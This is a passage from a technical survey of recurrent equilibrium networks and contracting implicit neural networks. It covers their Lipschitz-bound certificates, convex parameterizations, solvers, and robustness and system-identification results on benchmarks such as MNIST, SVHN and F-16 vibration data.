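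Both parameterizations are complete up to ε. Given a valid W and Λ, split Λ(I − W) into its symmetric and skew-symmetric parts. The skew part is S, and the symmetric part, minus the prescribed terms, must equal VᵀV + εI. This is always possible in the first parameterization, since multiplying Λ by a large number enlarges the symmetric part without changing W. In the second, Λ cannot be rescaled freely, because the condition contains Λ both linearly and quadratically. For a fixed ε, the second parameterization covers the networks for which some Λ gives M ⪰ 2εI, and it covers any other valid network if ε is small enough.

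### Computing and differentiating the output

Repeating z ← σ(Wz + Ux + b) can fail to reach the solution even when a unique one exists. For the neuron with W = −99 and Ux + b = 1, the solution is 0.01, but repeating the update from zero alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The damped iteration works for α below 0.02. In general, the largest safe α shrinks as 1/L², and both research teams saw L grow during training.

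Peaceman–Rachford splitting avoids this limit by treating the linear part and the activations in turn. It keeps an auxiliary vector u alongside z and repeats four steps:

1. r = 2z − u
2. s = (I + α(I − W))⁻¹(r + α(Ux + b))
3. u⁺ = 2s − r
4. z⁺ = σ_α(u⁺)

The method converges for every α > 0, at a speed that depends on α. Winston and Kolter found that it typically needs fewer iterations, but it requires a matrix inverse, which the solver must recompute whenever training changes W. The Lipschitz bound applies to the exact solution, but a solver that stops early returns only an approximation. In the digit experiments below, the solver's tolerance was 10⁻² in training and 10⁻⁴ in evaluation.

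Training needs derivatives of the solution, but not of the steps that led to it. Let q = Ux + b and let J be the diagonal matrix of the neurons' slopes at the solution. Differentiating the equilibrium equation gives dz = J(W dz + dq), and hence

dz = (I − JW)⁻¹J dq.

This is an application of the implicit function theorem. The computer can discard all intermediate iterates, which saves memory, and the backward pass only has to solve a linear system. The inverse always exists, for the same reason that the solution is unique. If p = JWp for some vector p, then p and Wp would satisfy the slope inequality in place of Δz and Δv, and the well-posedness condition would force p = 0.

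### Results on digits and house numbers

Revay and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 80 ReLU neurons on the MNIST digits. They attacked the networks with a fast gradient method, which perturbs each image along the gradient of the loss, up to a given Euclidean length.

| Equilibrium network | Certified bound | Observed bound | Test error | Error, attack ≤ 5 | Error, attack ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
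| Unconstrained | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% | 77.9% |
| Winston and Kolter | not computed | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
| Well-posed only | not computed | 9.8 | 2.03% | 56.0% | 82% |
| γ = 5 | 5 | 2.912 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.44% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |

Constraining the network to γ = 1 lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points and cut the observed bound from 239 to 0.865. The certificates were fairly tight, and for γ of 1 or less the attack reached 86% to 93% of the certified value. Lipschitz margin training, a 2018 method for feedforward networks that bounds each layer separately, reached an observed bound of 3.10 only with a test error of 12.23%. The equilibrium network with γ = 5 had a slightly lower observed bound and a test error of 1.81%.

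The link between the Lipschitz constant and robustness is weaker than it appears from these figures. The unconstrained network was far more sensitive at its worst point than the well-posed one, yet it made fewer errors under both attacks. A large constant may come from a few regions of the input space that are far from most test images. Under the larger attack, the network with γ = 5 did worse than even the unconstrained one, and only the tightest bounds clearly helped. A stronger attack could have raised any of these error rates.

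The unconstrained networks also became unstable during training in a number of runs, because nothing ensured that their equations had solutions. This never happened with the networks whose well-posedness was guaranteed.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Revay and colleagues used a single convolutional layer with 40 channels. With a bound of γ = 2, their network had a test error of 22.75%, compared with 19.5% for Winston and Kolter's network, but its error under attacks of size up to 10 was 56% rather than 72%. The observed bound was 0.8, 40% of the certified one. They suspected that this gap came from their multipliers, which they had forced to be equal within groups of neurons to save computation.

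Convolution also complicated the solver. Winston and Kolter use a Fourier transform to invert their matrix quickly, but that doesn't work here because the term W_oᵀW_o is not a convolution. Revay and colleagues switched to FISTA, an accelerated gradient method that needs no inverse. FISTA's convergence theory assumes a convex minimization problem, but the equilibrium equation is one only if ΛW is symmetric.

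### Sharper contraction conditions in 2026

*Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (2021) uses a different measure of distance, the largest change to any single pixel of an image. During training, it penalizes an upper bound on the corresponding Lipschitz constant instead of fixing the bound in advance.

In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) returned to the question of which weight matrices make the underlying dynamics contract in a constant metric, on which the second 2020 proof had failed. Their conditions involve finding a matrix P ≻ 0, a positive diagonal matrix Q and a contraction rate c > 0, or a factor ρ < 1 in discrete time. For a fixed rate, a change of variables turns each condition into an LMI.

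| Dynamics | Activation slopes in [−1, 1] | Activation slopes in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ = σ(Wz + Ux + b) | WᵀQW ≺ Q | [−ρ²P WᵀQ; QW P−2Q] ⪯ 0 |
| dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b) | [−2(1−c)P+WᵀQW P; P −Q] ⪯ 0 | [−2(1−c)P P+WᵀQ; P+QW −2Q] ⪯ 0 |

Here A ⪯ 0 means that −A is positive semidefinite. The bottom-right condition allows the most weight matrices. For one neuron it requires only w < 1, while each of the other three requires |w| < 1. For symmetric W it is exact and holds whenever the largest eigenvalue is below one. Four more conditions cover Hopfield networks, in which W multiplies the output of the activation function. They are equivalent to the first four with W transposed.

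Gokhale and colleagues call the conditions sharp because no tighter ones follow from the slope inequalities by the S-procedure. They are still stricter than well-posedness requires. Multiplying the bottom-right inequality by [I I] on the left and its transpose on the right gives QW + WᵀQ ⪯ 2Q − 2cP, which is the 2020 condition with Λ = Q and some margin. The converse fails, for example when W = [0 4; −4 0]. For weights in the smaller set, finding the solution takes less computation, since one can simulate the contracting dynamics without inverting a matrix. Gokhale and colleagues consider this advantage decisive for networks on large graphs, where the inverse in Peaceman–Rachford splitting would destroy the sparsity of the problem.

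Their parameterization follows from a Schur complement:

W = 2√(1−c) Q^(−1/2) T R − Q⁻¹R².

Here R is the square root of P, and T is any matrix with a spectral norm of at most 1. Free matrices X and Y and a free vector d determine T, R and Q through T = X(I + XᵀX)^(−1/2), R = YᵀY + εI and Q = diag(e^(−2d)).

For image classification, small feedforward networks compute X, Y, d and the input term from the image, so each image gets its own W. The equilibrium exists and the dynamics contract for every image. But the output is now only locally Lipschitz. The bound on its sensitivity grows with the size of the equilibrium, and the designer cannot prescribe a γ. This was deliberate, and *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026), a shorter version of the work, cites evidence that implicit models can represent more when their solution is only locally Lipschitz in the input.

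| Network | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy, augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revay and colleagues (2020) | 98.2% | 71.6% | not reported |
| Winston and Kolter (2020) | 99.1% | 74.0% (172,000 parameters) | 82.0% (854,000 parameters) |
| Gokhale and colleagues (2026) | 99.33% | 78.27% (134,000 parameters) | 82.30% (134,000 parameters) |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the new network matched the result Winston and Kolter got with augmented data, using less than a sixth of the parameters. The comparison covers only accuracy and size, and includes no adversarial attacks. Of the three designs, only the one by Revay and colleagues lets the user set a global Lipschitz bound before training.

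## 2021: Recurrent equilibrium networks

An equilibrium layer has no memory. In 2021 Revay and colleagues connected one to a linear system that does, and called the result a recurrent equilibrium network (REN). At each time step the model computes

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ + bₓ

vₜ = C₁xₜ + D₁₁wₜ + D₁₂uₜ + b_v

yₜ = C₂xₜ + D₂₁wₜ + D₂₂uₜ + b_y

wₜ = σ(vₜ).

The state x has n entries, and the vectors v and w contain the inputs and outputs of q neurons. The second and fourth equations together form an equilibrium layer whose external input is C₁xₜ + D₁₂uₜ + b_v. As in the feedback view of the first section, all learned parameters are in the linear part.

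The matrix D₁₁ determines how the neurons feed into one another within one time step. If it is zero, the model has a single layer of neurons. Otherwise the model can contain a deep network or a full equilibrium layer, as in the previous section.

### The contraction inequality

Run the model twice with the same input but from different initial states. In the difference of the two runs, the input and the biases cancel:

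Δxₜ₊₁ = AΔxₜ + B₁Δwₜ, Δvₜ = C₁Δxₜ + D₁₁Δwₜ.

Measure the gap by V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx with a constant matrix P ≻ 0. Control engineers call V a storage function, by analogy with the energy stored in a physical system. The model is contracting if V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. By the S-procedure and the slope inequality (Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≥ 0, it is enough that

V(Δxₜ) − V(Δxₜ₊₁) − 2(Δvₜ − Δwₜ)ᵀΛΔwₜ > 0

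for all Δxₜ and Δwₜ that are not both zero. Substituting the two difference equations turns this into

[P −C₁ᵀΛ; −ΛC₁ 2Λ−ΛD₁₁−D₁₁ᵀΛ] − [A B₁]ᵀP[A B₁] ≻ 0.

The upper left block, P − AᵀPA, must be positive definite, so the linear part has to be stable by itself. The lower right block contains the well-posedness condition for equilibrium networks with D₁₁ in place of W, so the neurons' equation has exactly one solution at every step. The off-diagonal blocks account for the loop from the state to the neurons and back.

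Take one state and one ReLU neuron, with D₁₁ = 0, A = 0.5, C₁ = 0.5 and P = 1. The matrix becomes

[0.75 −0.5(Λ+B₁); −0.5(Λ+B₁) 2Λ−B₁²].

For B₁ = 0.4 and Λ = 1 its determinant is 0.89, and the inequality holds. For B₁ = 1.2 the determinant is −0.25Λ² + 0.9Λ − 1.44, which is negative for every Λ. Choosing another P would not help, because only the ratio of Λ to P matters here.

The model that fails the test does let runs drift apart. When the neuron's slope is s, one step multiplies the gap between two runs by A + sB₁C₁ = 0.5 + 0.6s. This factor reaches 1.1 at s = 1, so the gap grows by 10% per step while both runs keep the neuron active. With B₁ = 0.4, the factor stays between 0.5 and 0.7. The test is exact in this small case because it accepts every B₁ between −3 and 1, which are the values that keep the factor strictly between −1 and 1.

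### Adding an input-output constraint

Contraction alone does not limit how strongly a model reacts to a change in its input. *BoBDeLaN* (2026) uses a REN in a robot controller to infer context from past measurements. It therefore also prescribes a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much measurement errors can change the context signal.

For a general incremental IQC, write

s(Δu, Δy) = ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu

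and require V(Δxₜ₊₁) − V(Δxₜ) ≤ s(Δuₜ, Δyₜ) at every step. Summed over time, the left side telescopes to the final storage minus the initial storage. The final storage cannot be negative, so the sum of s is at least −V(Δx₀). This is the incremental IQC of the first section, with V(Δx₀) as the allowance for different initial states. Adding the slope inequality as before gives the condition

```
[ P       −C₁ᵀΛ                  C₂ᵀSᵀ              ]
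[ −ΛC₁    2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ      D₂₁ᵀSᵀ − ΛD₁₂      ]
[ SC₂     SD₂₁ − D₁₂ᵀΛ           R + SD₂₂ + D₂₂ᵀSᵀ  ]

  − [A B₁ B₂]ᵀ P [A B₁ B₂]  +  [C₂ D₂₁ D₂₂]ᵀ Q [C₂ D₂₁ D₂₂]  ≻  0
```

The three rows correspond to Δx, Δw and Δu. The four blocks in the top left are those of the contraction inequality. The term ΛD₁₂ comes from the input's effect on the neurons, and the terms with S come from the product of input and output changes. The bottom right block also contains R, the allowance for the input change. On the last line, the term with P is the storage one step later, and the term with Q penalizes changes in the model's output. For a Lipschitz bound γ, S is zero, so the only off-diagonal blocks left in the large matrix are those with Λ.

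Setting Δu = 0 shows that the condition also implies contraction. The term with Q is never positive, so the remaining terms must satisfy the contraction inequality on their own. *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2023) makes the same argument in continuous time, using the derivative of V instead of its change over one step.

The bound can also depend on frequency. Revay and colleagues pass the input of a REN with Lipschitz bound γ through a stable linear filter W₂, and its output through the inverse of a stable linear filter W₁. This inverse must also be stable. The combined model satisfies ‖W₁Δy‖ ≤ γ‖W₂Δu‖. A designer can use this to make a model insensitive to high-frequency sensor noise while letting it respond to slow changes.

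### Making the condition convex

The contraction inequality contains the products AᵀPA and ΛC₁, so it is not convex in the weights, P and Λ together. Revay and colleagues combined two devices from earlier sections, the redundant form with a matrix E on the left and the change of variables that absorbs Λ:

Exₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ + G₁wₜ + G₂uₜ + …, Λvₜ = K₁xₜ + L₁wₜ + L₂uₜ + …

Here F = EA, G₁ = EB₁ and G₂ = EB₂, while K₁ = ΛC₁, L₁ = ΛD₁₁ and L₂ = ΛD₁₂. With one more unknown matrix Π ≻ 0, the convex condition is H ≻ 0 for

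```
      [ E + Eᵀ − Π    −K₁ᵀ              Fᵀ  ]
H  =  [ −K₁           2Λ − L₁ − L₁ᵀ     G₁ᵀ ]
      [ F             G₁                Π   ]
```

Every entry is linear in the new unknowns. To recover the original inequality, set P = EᵀΠ⁻¹E and take the Schur complement with respect to Π. This subtracts [F G₁]ᵀΠ⁻¹[F G₁], which equals [A B₁]ᵀP[A B₁]. The upper left block is then E + Eᵀ − Π instead of P, but it is never larger than P, because

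P − (E + Eᵀ − Π) = (E − Π)ᵀΠ⁻¹(E − Π) ⪰ 0.

The change of form excludes no models, because for any weights that satisfy the original inequality with some P, choosing E = Π = P makes the two blocks equal.

### Reading the weights off a free matrix

Let X be any square matrix with 2n + q rows, and let H = XᵀX + εI. Partition H into nine blocks with n, q and n rows and columns. Matching them with the matrix above gives

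F = H₃₁, G₁ = H₃₂, Π = H₃₃, K₁ = −H₂₁ and E = ½(H₁₁ + Π + Y − Yᵀ),

where Y is another free matrix. E is always invertible, since E + Eᵀ = H₁₁ + Π is positive definite.

The middle block must still satisfy H₂₂ = 2Λ − L₁ − L₁ᵀ. In an acyclic REN, D₁₁ is strictly lower triangular, so each neuron depends only on the neurons before it. The block then splits in only one way, where Λ is half the diagonal of H₂₂ and L₁ is the part of H₂₂ below the diagonal with its sign reversed. The diagonal entries of a positive definite matrix are positive, so Λ is a valid multiplier.

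A full D₁₁ needs further free variables, a vector g and a square matrix Z:

Λ = diag(e^g), L₁ = Λ − ½(H₂₂ + Z − Zᵀ).

In both cases, A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹G₁, C₁ = Λ⁻¹K₁ and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹L₁. The other weights and the biases do not appear in the contraction inequality, so they are unconstrained during training.

For one state and one neuron, X has three rows. Let all its entries on and above the diagonal be 1 and the rest 0, and let Y = 0. Ignoring ε,

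H = [1 1 1; 1 2 2; 1 2 3].

The blocks give F = 1, G₁ = 2, Π = 3, K₁ = −1, E = 2 and Λ = 1, so A = 0.5, B₁ = 1, C₁ = −1 and D₁₁ = 0. One step multiplies the gap by 0.5 − s, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5 for every slope s. Any other nine numbers in X would also give a contracting model.

As with the equilibrium networks of 2020, the parameterization is complete when only stability is required, but with a fixed (Q, S, R) it misses models that satisfy the inequality by too small a margin. In the theorem behind their parameterization, Gokhale and colleagues assume a full-rank matrix instead of using the constant ε. Their factorization produces exactly the weights that meet their certificate, but it covers a narrower class of networks.

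Acyclic RENs are the usual choice in practice because a computer can evaluate their neurons one after another without an equilibrium solver. Barbara, Revay and colleagues (2023) implemented only acyclic RENs in their software package, *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl*. They reported that acyclic RENs are much faster to evaluate and train than full RENs and perform similarly across a range of problems.

They found that the most computationally demanding step in training was converting the free parameters to weights, which includes a matrix inverse. The program has to repeat this conversion only after a parameter update. In reinforcement learning, a controller may run for many time steps between updates, so the package computes the weights once and stores them.

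The parameters are also redundant. An acyclic REN with 10 states and 20 neurons has 690 adjustable entries in A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁, whereas X alone has 1,600.

### Setting the contraction rate

To guarantee a rate ᾱ, one replaces P by ᾱ²P in the upper left block of the contraction inequality. V then shrinks by at least the factor ᾱ² per step, so the model contracts at rate ᾱ, with an overshoot β whose square is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. In the direct parameterization only one formula changes:

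E = ½(H₁₁ + Π/ᾱ² + Y − Yᵀ).

A smaller ᾱ increases E, and dividing by E then shrinks A and B₁. With ᾱ = 0.5 and the same X as above, E rises from 2 to 6.5. This gives A ≈ 0.154 and B₁ ≈ 0.308, so the factor per step lies between −0.154 and 0.154.

A fast rate also shortens the model's memory. According to *Model Parameterisations* in the RobustNeuralNetworks.jl documentation, users can set ᾱ, and its default of 1 requires contraction but no particular speed. The documentation also recommends different starting points for different tasks. Sampling X at random typically gives short memory. For long memory, one can start from E = F = Π = I, which makes A almost the identity matrix, so the state changes very slowly unless something drives it.

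### Weights for a prescribed (Q, S, R)

An input-output constraint adds a row and a column for Δu. Eliminating them with a Schur complement requires that

R_D = R + SD₂₂ + D₂₂ᵀSᵀ + D₂₂ᵀQD₂₂ ≻ 0,

which is a condition on the direct path from input to output alone. Once D₂₂ satisfies it, the designer leaves C₂, D₂₁, G₂ and L₂ free and computes

H = XᵀX + εI + U R_D⁻¹ Uᵀ − [C₂ D₂₁ 0]ᵀ Q [C₂ D₂₁ 0],

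where U stacks C₂ᵀ(Sᵀ + QD₂₂), D₂₁ᵀ(Sᵀ + QD₂₂) − L₂ and G₂. The last two terms of H are positive semidefinite, and they cancel what the constraint subtracts. The other weights follow from the blocks of H as before, with B₂ = E⁻¹G₂ and D₁₂ = Λ⁻¹L₂. In a model without states and with D₂₂ = 0, a Lipschitz constraint reduces the two terms to the ones with 1/γ that made the equilibrium networks of 2020 respect their bound.

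It remains to construct D₂₂. For a Lipschitz bound, R_D = γI − D₂₂ᵀD₂₂/γ, so the spectral norm of D₂₂ must be below γ. If the model has as many outputs as inputs, take free square matrices X₃ and Y₃ and set

M = X₃ᵀX₃ + Y₃ − Y₃ᵀ + εI, N = (I − M)(I + M)⁻¹, D₂₂ = γN.

The norm of N is below 1, because |(I + M)z|² − |(I − M)z|² = 4zᵀMz is positive for every nonzero z. The formula for N is a variant of the Cayley transform, which turns free matrices into a matrix with orthonormal columns. Without the terms X₃ᵀX₃ and εI, the columns of N would be exactly orthonormal. For one input and one output, N is (1 − M)/(1 + M), which falls from almost 1 towards −1 as M grows from ε.

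If there are more outputs than inputs, one adds Z₃ᵀZ₃ to M, where Z₃ is a free matrix, and stacks −2Z₃(I + M)⁻¹ below the square block. With more inputs than outputs, the transpose of this construction works.

For a general constraint with Q negative definite, completing the square gives

D₂₂ = −Q⁻¹Sᵀ + L_Q⁻¹ N L_R, with L_QᵀL_Q = −Q and L_RᵀL_R = R − SQ⁻¹Sᵀ.

The second factorization needs R − SQ⁻¹Sᵀ ≻ 0, which rules out contradictory requirements. If a model must have both an input passivity index ν and an output passivity index ρ, this matrix is (1/(2ρ) − 2ν)I, so the product νρ must be below 1/4. RobustNeuralNetworks.jl imposes the same limit. If only input passivity is required, then Q = 0, and D₂₂ = νI + M satisfies the condition without any factorization.

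### What the class contains

Many established models are RENs with some blocks set to zero:

| Model | Choice of blocks |
|---|---|
| Stable linear system | B₁ = 0, D₂₁ = 0 |
| Contracting recurrent networks of the 2020 convex parameterization | D₁₁ = 0 |
| Deep feedforward network | no state, nonzero blocks of D₁₁ only below the diagonal |
| Wiener model (linear system followed by a static nonlinearity) | B₁ = 0 |
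| Hammerstein model (static nonlinearity followed by a linear system) | C₁ = 0 |

The contraction certificate covers these models whenever their linear part is stable and their static part is well-posed. A large enough P satisfies the inequality for a Wiener model, because the neurons never act on the state. In a Hammerstein model the state never acts on the neurons, so a large enough Λ is sufficient. Revay and colleagues also show that the class includes all sets of contracting recurrent networks and echo state networks known at the time. Even including every stable linear system was an advance. Manchester and colleagues point out that earlier sets of contracting recurrent networks left some of these systems out.

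RENs can also approximate many systems that they cannot represent exactly. In *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) proved this for contracting systems with a finite Lipschitz bound. For any such system, any limit on the size of its inputs and any desired error, some REN matches the system's output to within that error at every time step.

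The proof relies on the fading memory of such a system: inputs from the distant past hardly affect the present output. A static function of a finite window of recent inputs can therefore approximate the system. A REN can store that window in its state, shifting it by one place per step, and compute the static function with its neurons. The theorem gives no estimate of how many states and neurons are required, and no guarantee that the approximating REN keeps the original system's Lipschitz bound. The REN constructed this way could be very large if the system has a long memory.

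### What the certificate leaves out

The inequality is sufficient for contraction but not necessary, and *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, describes it in those terms. It requires one constant quadratic metric P for all states and inputs, and a diagonal multiplier Λ, because the richer multipliers of 2019 are invalid. Some contracting RENs fail the test. Consider two states and one neuron with

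A = [0 0.9; −0.9 0], B₁ = [0; 0.9], C₁ = [1 1], D₁₁ = 0.

When the neuron's slope is s, a step turns the gap (a, b) into 0.9·(b, −(1 − s)a + sb). Neither new entry can exceed 0.9 times the larger of |a| and |b| in size, so the model is contracting for every input, but no constant P certifies this. At slope 0, the step rotates the gap by a quarter turn and shrinks it to 0.9 times its length. For V to fall under this step for every gap, the ellipses on which V is constant must be so nearly round that V(1, 1) is more than 1.62 times V(0, 1). At slope 1, the step then takes (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.9), which raises V by more than 31%.

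The direct parameterization cannot produce these weights, although a larger REN can approximate the model's behavior. Metrics that vary with the state would allow more models. Manchester and colleagues cite earlier work that extends their convex conditions to such metrics, but the REN parameterization keeps P constant.

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025) note in *R2DN* that it is also not straightforward to parameterize RENs whose weight matrices have a given sparsity pattern, such as convolutions. This difficulty and the computation the equilibrium layer requires led them to develop a version without that layer, which a later section covers.

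### Random models with guaranteed stability

Every parameter vector gives a contracting model, so sampling a random vector always produces a contracting model. This is useful for echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with random, fixed dynamics and a trained output map. Their designers otherwise have to make sure the random dynamics are stable.

JuliaHub's *(Convex) Nonlinear Control with REN* uses the echo state network as part of a controller. The program samples a contracting REN with 50 states and 500 neurons, then fits only C₂, D₂₁, D₂₂ and b_y, which contain 552 parameters for one input and one output. The output is linear in these parameters. Under the Youla parameterization used here (explained in a later section), the response of the whole loop is also linear in them, apart from a fixed term. Fitting them to minimize a convex objective under convex constraints is therefore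 a convex problem, and an ordinary solver can find the global optimum.

The plant in the example is a second-order linear system. The solver had to keep the output small after random disturbance steps of up to 10 units while holding the control signal between −5 and 5. In a test with square waves of increasing height, the controller returned the output to zero unless the control signal reached a limit, in which case some error remained.

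Contraction holds for any fitted output map, because the output weights do not appear in the contraction inequality. The limit on the control signal was imposed only for the sampled disturbances, so it may not hold for others. The procedure also does not prescribe the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the fitted weights.

### Shrinking a trained network

A large REN may be too slow for a small on-board computer. Standard order-reduction methods for linear systems could shrink the REN's state, but they generally invalidate the certificate. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, avoids this by reusing the matrix P from training.

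The method restricts the state to a subspace. Let T be a matrix with n rows and fewer, linearly independent columns, and write the large state as x = Tx̂. The full model's next state generally lies outside the subspace, so the reduced model moves it to the nearest point inside, with distance measured by P:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = (TᵀPT)⁻¹TᵀP (ATx̂ₜ + B₁wₜ + B₂uₜ + bₓ).

The neurons and the output use Tx̂ in place of x. This kind of projection never increases V, so the storage after each step is no larger than it would be without the projection. The other terms of the inequality do not change. Therefore, for every T, even one that makes the model useless, the reduced model satisfies the same condition with the smaller matrix TᵀPT and the same Λ, (Q, S, R) and rate ᾱ.

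Accuracy depends on choosing T well. Shakib adapts an iterative method for linear systems, which matches the reduced system's response to the original's at selected complex frequencies. Each round moves these frequencies to the mirror images of the reduced system's eigenvalues across the unit circle and builds a new T. The iteration may not converge, but every intermediate model keeps the certificate, so one can stop after any round.

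Shakib tested the method on a randomly generated REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and a Lipschitz bound of 2. For a reduced model with 10 states, the error in response to white noise was less than a tenth of the response. Reduced models with 1 to 50 states typically had errors of a few percent, although adding states did not always lower the error. Their observed Lipschitz bounds all stayed below 2 and close to that of the full model.

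The reduction to 10 states cuts A, B₁ and C₁ from 30,000 entries to 2,100. But the size of D₁₁ and the number of neurons to evaluate at each step stay the same. Shakib leaves removing neurons and bounding the output error to future work. The test network was random, so the example does not show how much redundancy a trained REN contains.

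## 2021–2026: Fitting dynamical models and state estimators to data

Revay and colleagues designed RENs partly for system identification, which means building a model of a dynamical system from recorded inputs and outputs. Engineers use such a model to simulate a machine or design its controller, so it has to run for a long time without correction. The criterion that fits this use is the simulation error, Σ|yₜ − ỹₜ|², where ỹ is the recorded output and y is the whole output sequence the model computes from only an initial state and the recorded input. Another criterion, the one-step-ahead error, takes less computation. It measures how well the model predicts each output sample from the recorded preceding ones.

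A model with a small one-step error can still be unstable, even if the data come from a stable system. Suppose the true system is xₜ₊₁ = 0.99xₜ + uₜ and noise shifts the estimated coefficient to 1.01. Each one-step prediction is off by 2% of the state, but after 1,000 steps without input, the true state has almost vanished while the model's state has grown about 21,000-fold. Minimizing the simulation error penalizes such growth, but only for the inputs and durations in the training data.

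In *A guided residual search for nonlinear state-space identification* (2026), a small neural network learned the nonlinear part of a model of F-16 fighter jet vibrations from one-step errors. Its training loss fell steadily, but the complete model's simulation error soon rose and fluctuated widely. The paper's suggested explanation is that training may have raised the network's Lipschitz constant, so that errors grew faster once the model ran on its own predictions. Identification can also fail to preserve physical properties such as passivity. According to *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems* (2023), even linear identification does not automatically preserve passivity when the true system is known to be passive.

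### The F-16 and Wiener–Hammerstein benchmarks

In the F-16 test, a shaker mounted on a wing vibrates the parked aircraft while three accelerometers record the response. The data come from seven experiments of 73,728 samples each, with multisine inputs (sums of many sine waves) of varying amplitude. Revay and colleagues trained on four experiments and tested on the other three. Each model had about 118,000 parameters, so the REN had 75 states and 150 neurons, the LSTM had 170 units, and the plain recurrent network had 340 neurons.

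The errors below are the norm of the simulation error divided by the norm of the recorded output. The observed bounds come from a gradient search for the most damaging input change.

| Certified bound γ | Acyclic REN: observed bound | Acyclic REN: error | Full REN: observed bound | Full REN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
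| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| none prescribed | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.3 | 16.8% |

Compared with requiring contraction alone, prescribing γ = 10 made the acyclic REN about ten times less sensitive but nearly doubled its error. For γ up to 40, the search reached at least 85% of the certified bound, so the certificates were tight. Full RENs, which need an equilibrium solver, had slightly larger errors than acyclic RENs in every row, but Revay and colleagues did not consider the difference significant.

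The LSTM fitted slightly worse than the REN without a prescribed bound. The robust recurrent network from the 2020 convex parameterization, which lacks the matrix D₁₁, had an error of 24%. The plain recurrent network amplified a small adversarial change to the input by a factor of 980, and the LSTM by a factor of 290. Two RENs with prescribed bounds amplified such a change by factors of 37 and 8.6.

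The Wiener–Hammerstein benchmark is an electronic system with a static nonlinearity between two linear filters and strong noise added inside the system. The models had about 42,000 parameters and were trained on two multisine recordings of 8,192 samples each. The test used another multisine and a sine sweep, both without the added noise. RENs again gave the best trade-off between error and sensitivity, and were typically about 100 times less sensitive than the plain recurrent network.

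These results date from 2021 to 2023, and the baselines were older recurrent designs. *A guided residual search* compares the F-16 test errors of a linear approximation and nonlinear feedback models, so it does not show where RENs now rank. A later section covers faster models tested on the same data.

### Does built-in stability improve generalization?

*Regularised neural network-based nonlinear system identification with prior system knowledge* (Frank, Holicki and colleagues, 2026) tests models on inputs unlike those in training. Its hybrid model connects a known linear approximation of the system to a recurrent network that learns the rest. Barrier terms in the loss keep the ℓ2 gain of the whole model below a prescribed value. This guarantee bounds only the signals themselves, not differences between them, so they could use richer multipliers that fail for Lipschitz bounds. On a simulated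 pendulum, the richer multipliers gave no smaller gain bound than diagonal ones.

The baselines included an LSTM and ReLiNet, a network that computes a new linear system at every step. Both were also tested in stabilized versions. The stabilized LSTM is constrained to be input-to-state stable (ISS), which means that the effect of the initial state fades and the size of the input then limits the size of the state. Each table cell gives the normalized error on familiar inputs, then on new ones.

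| Model | Guarantee | Pendulum | Four masses on springs | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 0.021 / 0.175 | 0.021 / 0.491 | 0.462 / 0.562 |
| Constrained LSTM | ISS | 0.021 / 0.126 | 0.022 / 0.236 | 0.702 / 1.005 |
| ReLiNet | none | 0.024 / 0.189 | 0.055 / 0.228 | 0.378 / 0.422 |
| Stable ReLiNet | exponential stability | 0.013 / 0.124 | 0.084 / 0.232 | 0.396 / 0.486 |
| Constrained RNN | ℓ2 gain | 0.599 / 0.697 | 0.097 / 0.222 | 0.504 / 0.642 |
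| Hybrid model | ℓ2 gain | 0.019 / 0.040 | 0.057 / 0.155 | 0.427 / 0.534 |

The new inputs for the pendulum and the masses differed in amplitude. For the ship, which was also simulated, maneuvers were more frequent and the rudders and propellers covered a wider range.

Stabilizing the networks had mixed results. It reduced the error on new inputs by roughly a third for both networks on the pendulum, and halved it for the LSTM on the masses. It made no real difference to ReLiNet on the masses, and it made both networks worse on the ship. The hybrid model was clearly the best on new inputs for the first two systems, but it also started from a linear model. No other model combined that linear model with an unconstrained network, so the experiment cannot show how much of the lead came from stability.

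The ship has six inputs and four outputs, and Frank and colleagues suspect that a single gain bound helps little for such systems. Their linear ship model takes forces as inputs, but the data contain wind measurements and actuator commands, so the network also had to learn to convert these into forces.

The constraint reliably limited the worst case. On the pendulum, a gradient search found inputs for which the LSTM's gain was about a hundred times the hybrid model's certified limit of 10.

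*Dissipative Latent Residual Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Modeling and Identification* (2026) also corrects a physical model with a network, but constrains the correction so that it can only remove energy. If the physical model is input-to-state stable, the corrected model is too. A stability requirement can exclude the true system, however. University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that a method requiring stability only within a region of the state space identified systems that methods requiring global stability could not.

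### Chaos-free networks

LSTMs and similar gated networks can behave chaotically even without input. The chaos-free network (CFN), a design from machine learning, avoids this by updating its state h as

hₜ₊₁ = fₜ ∘ tanh(hₜ) + iₜ ∘ tanh(Wuₜ + b),

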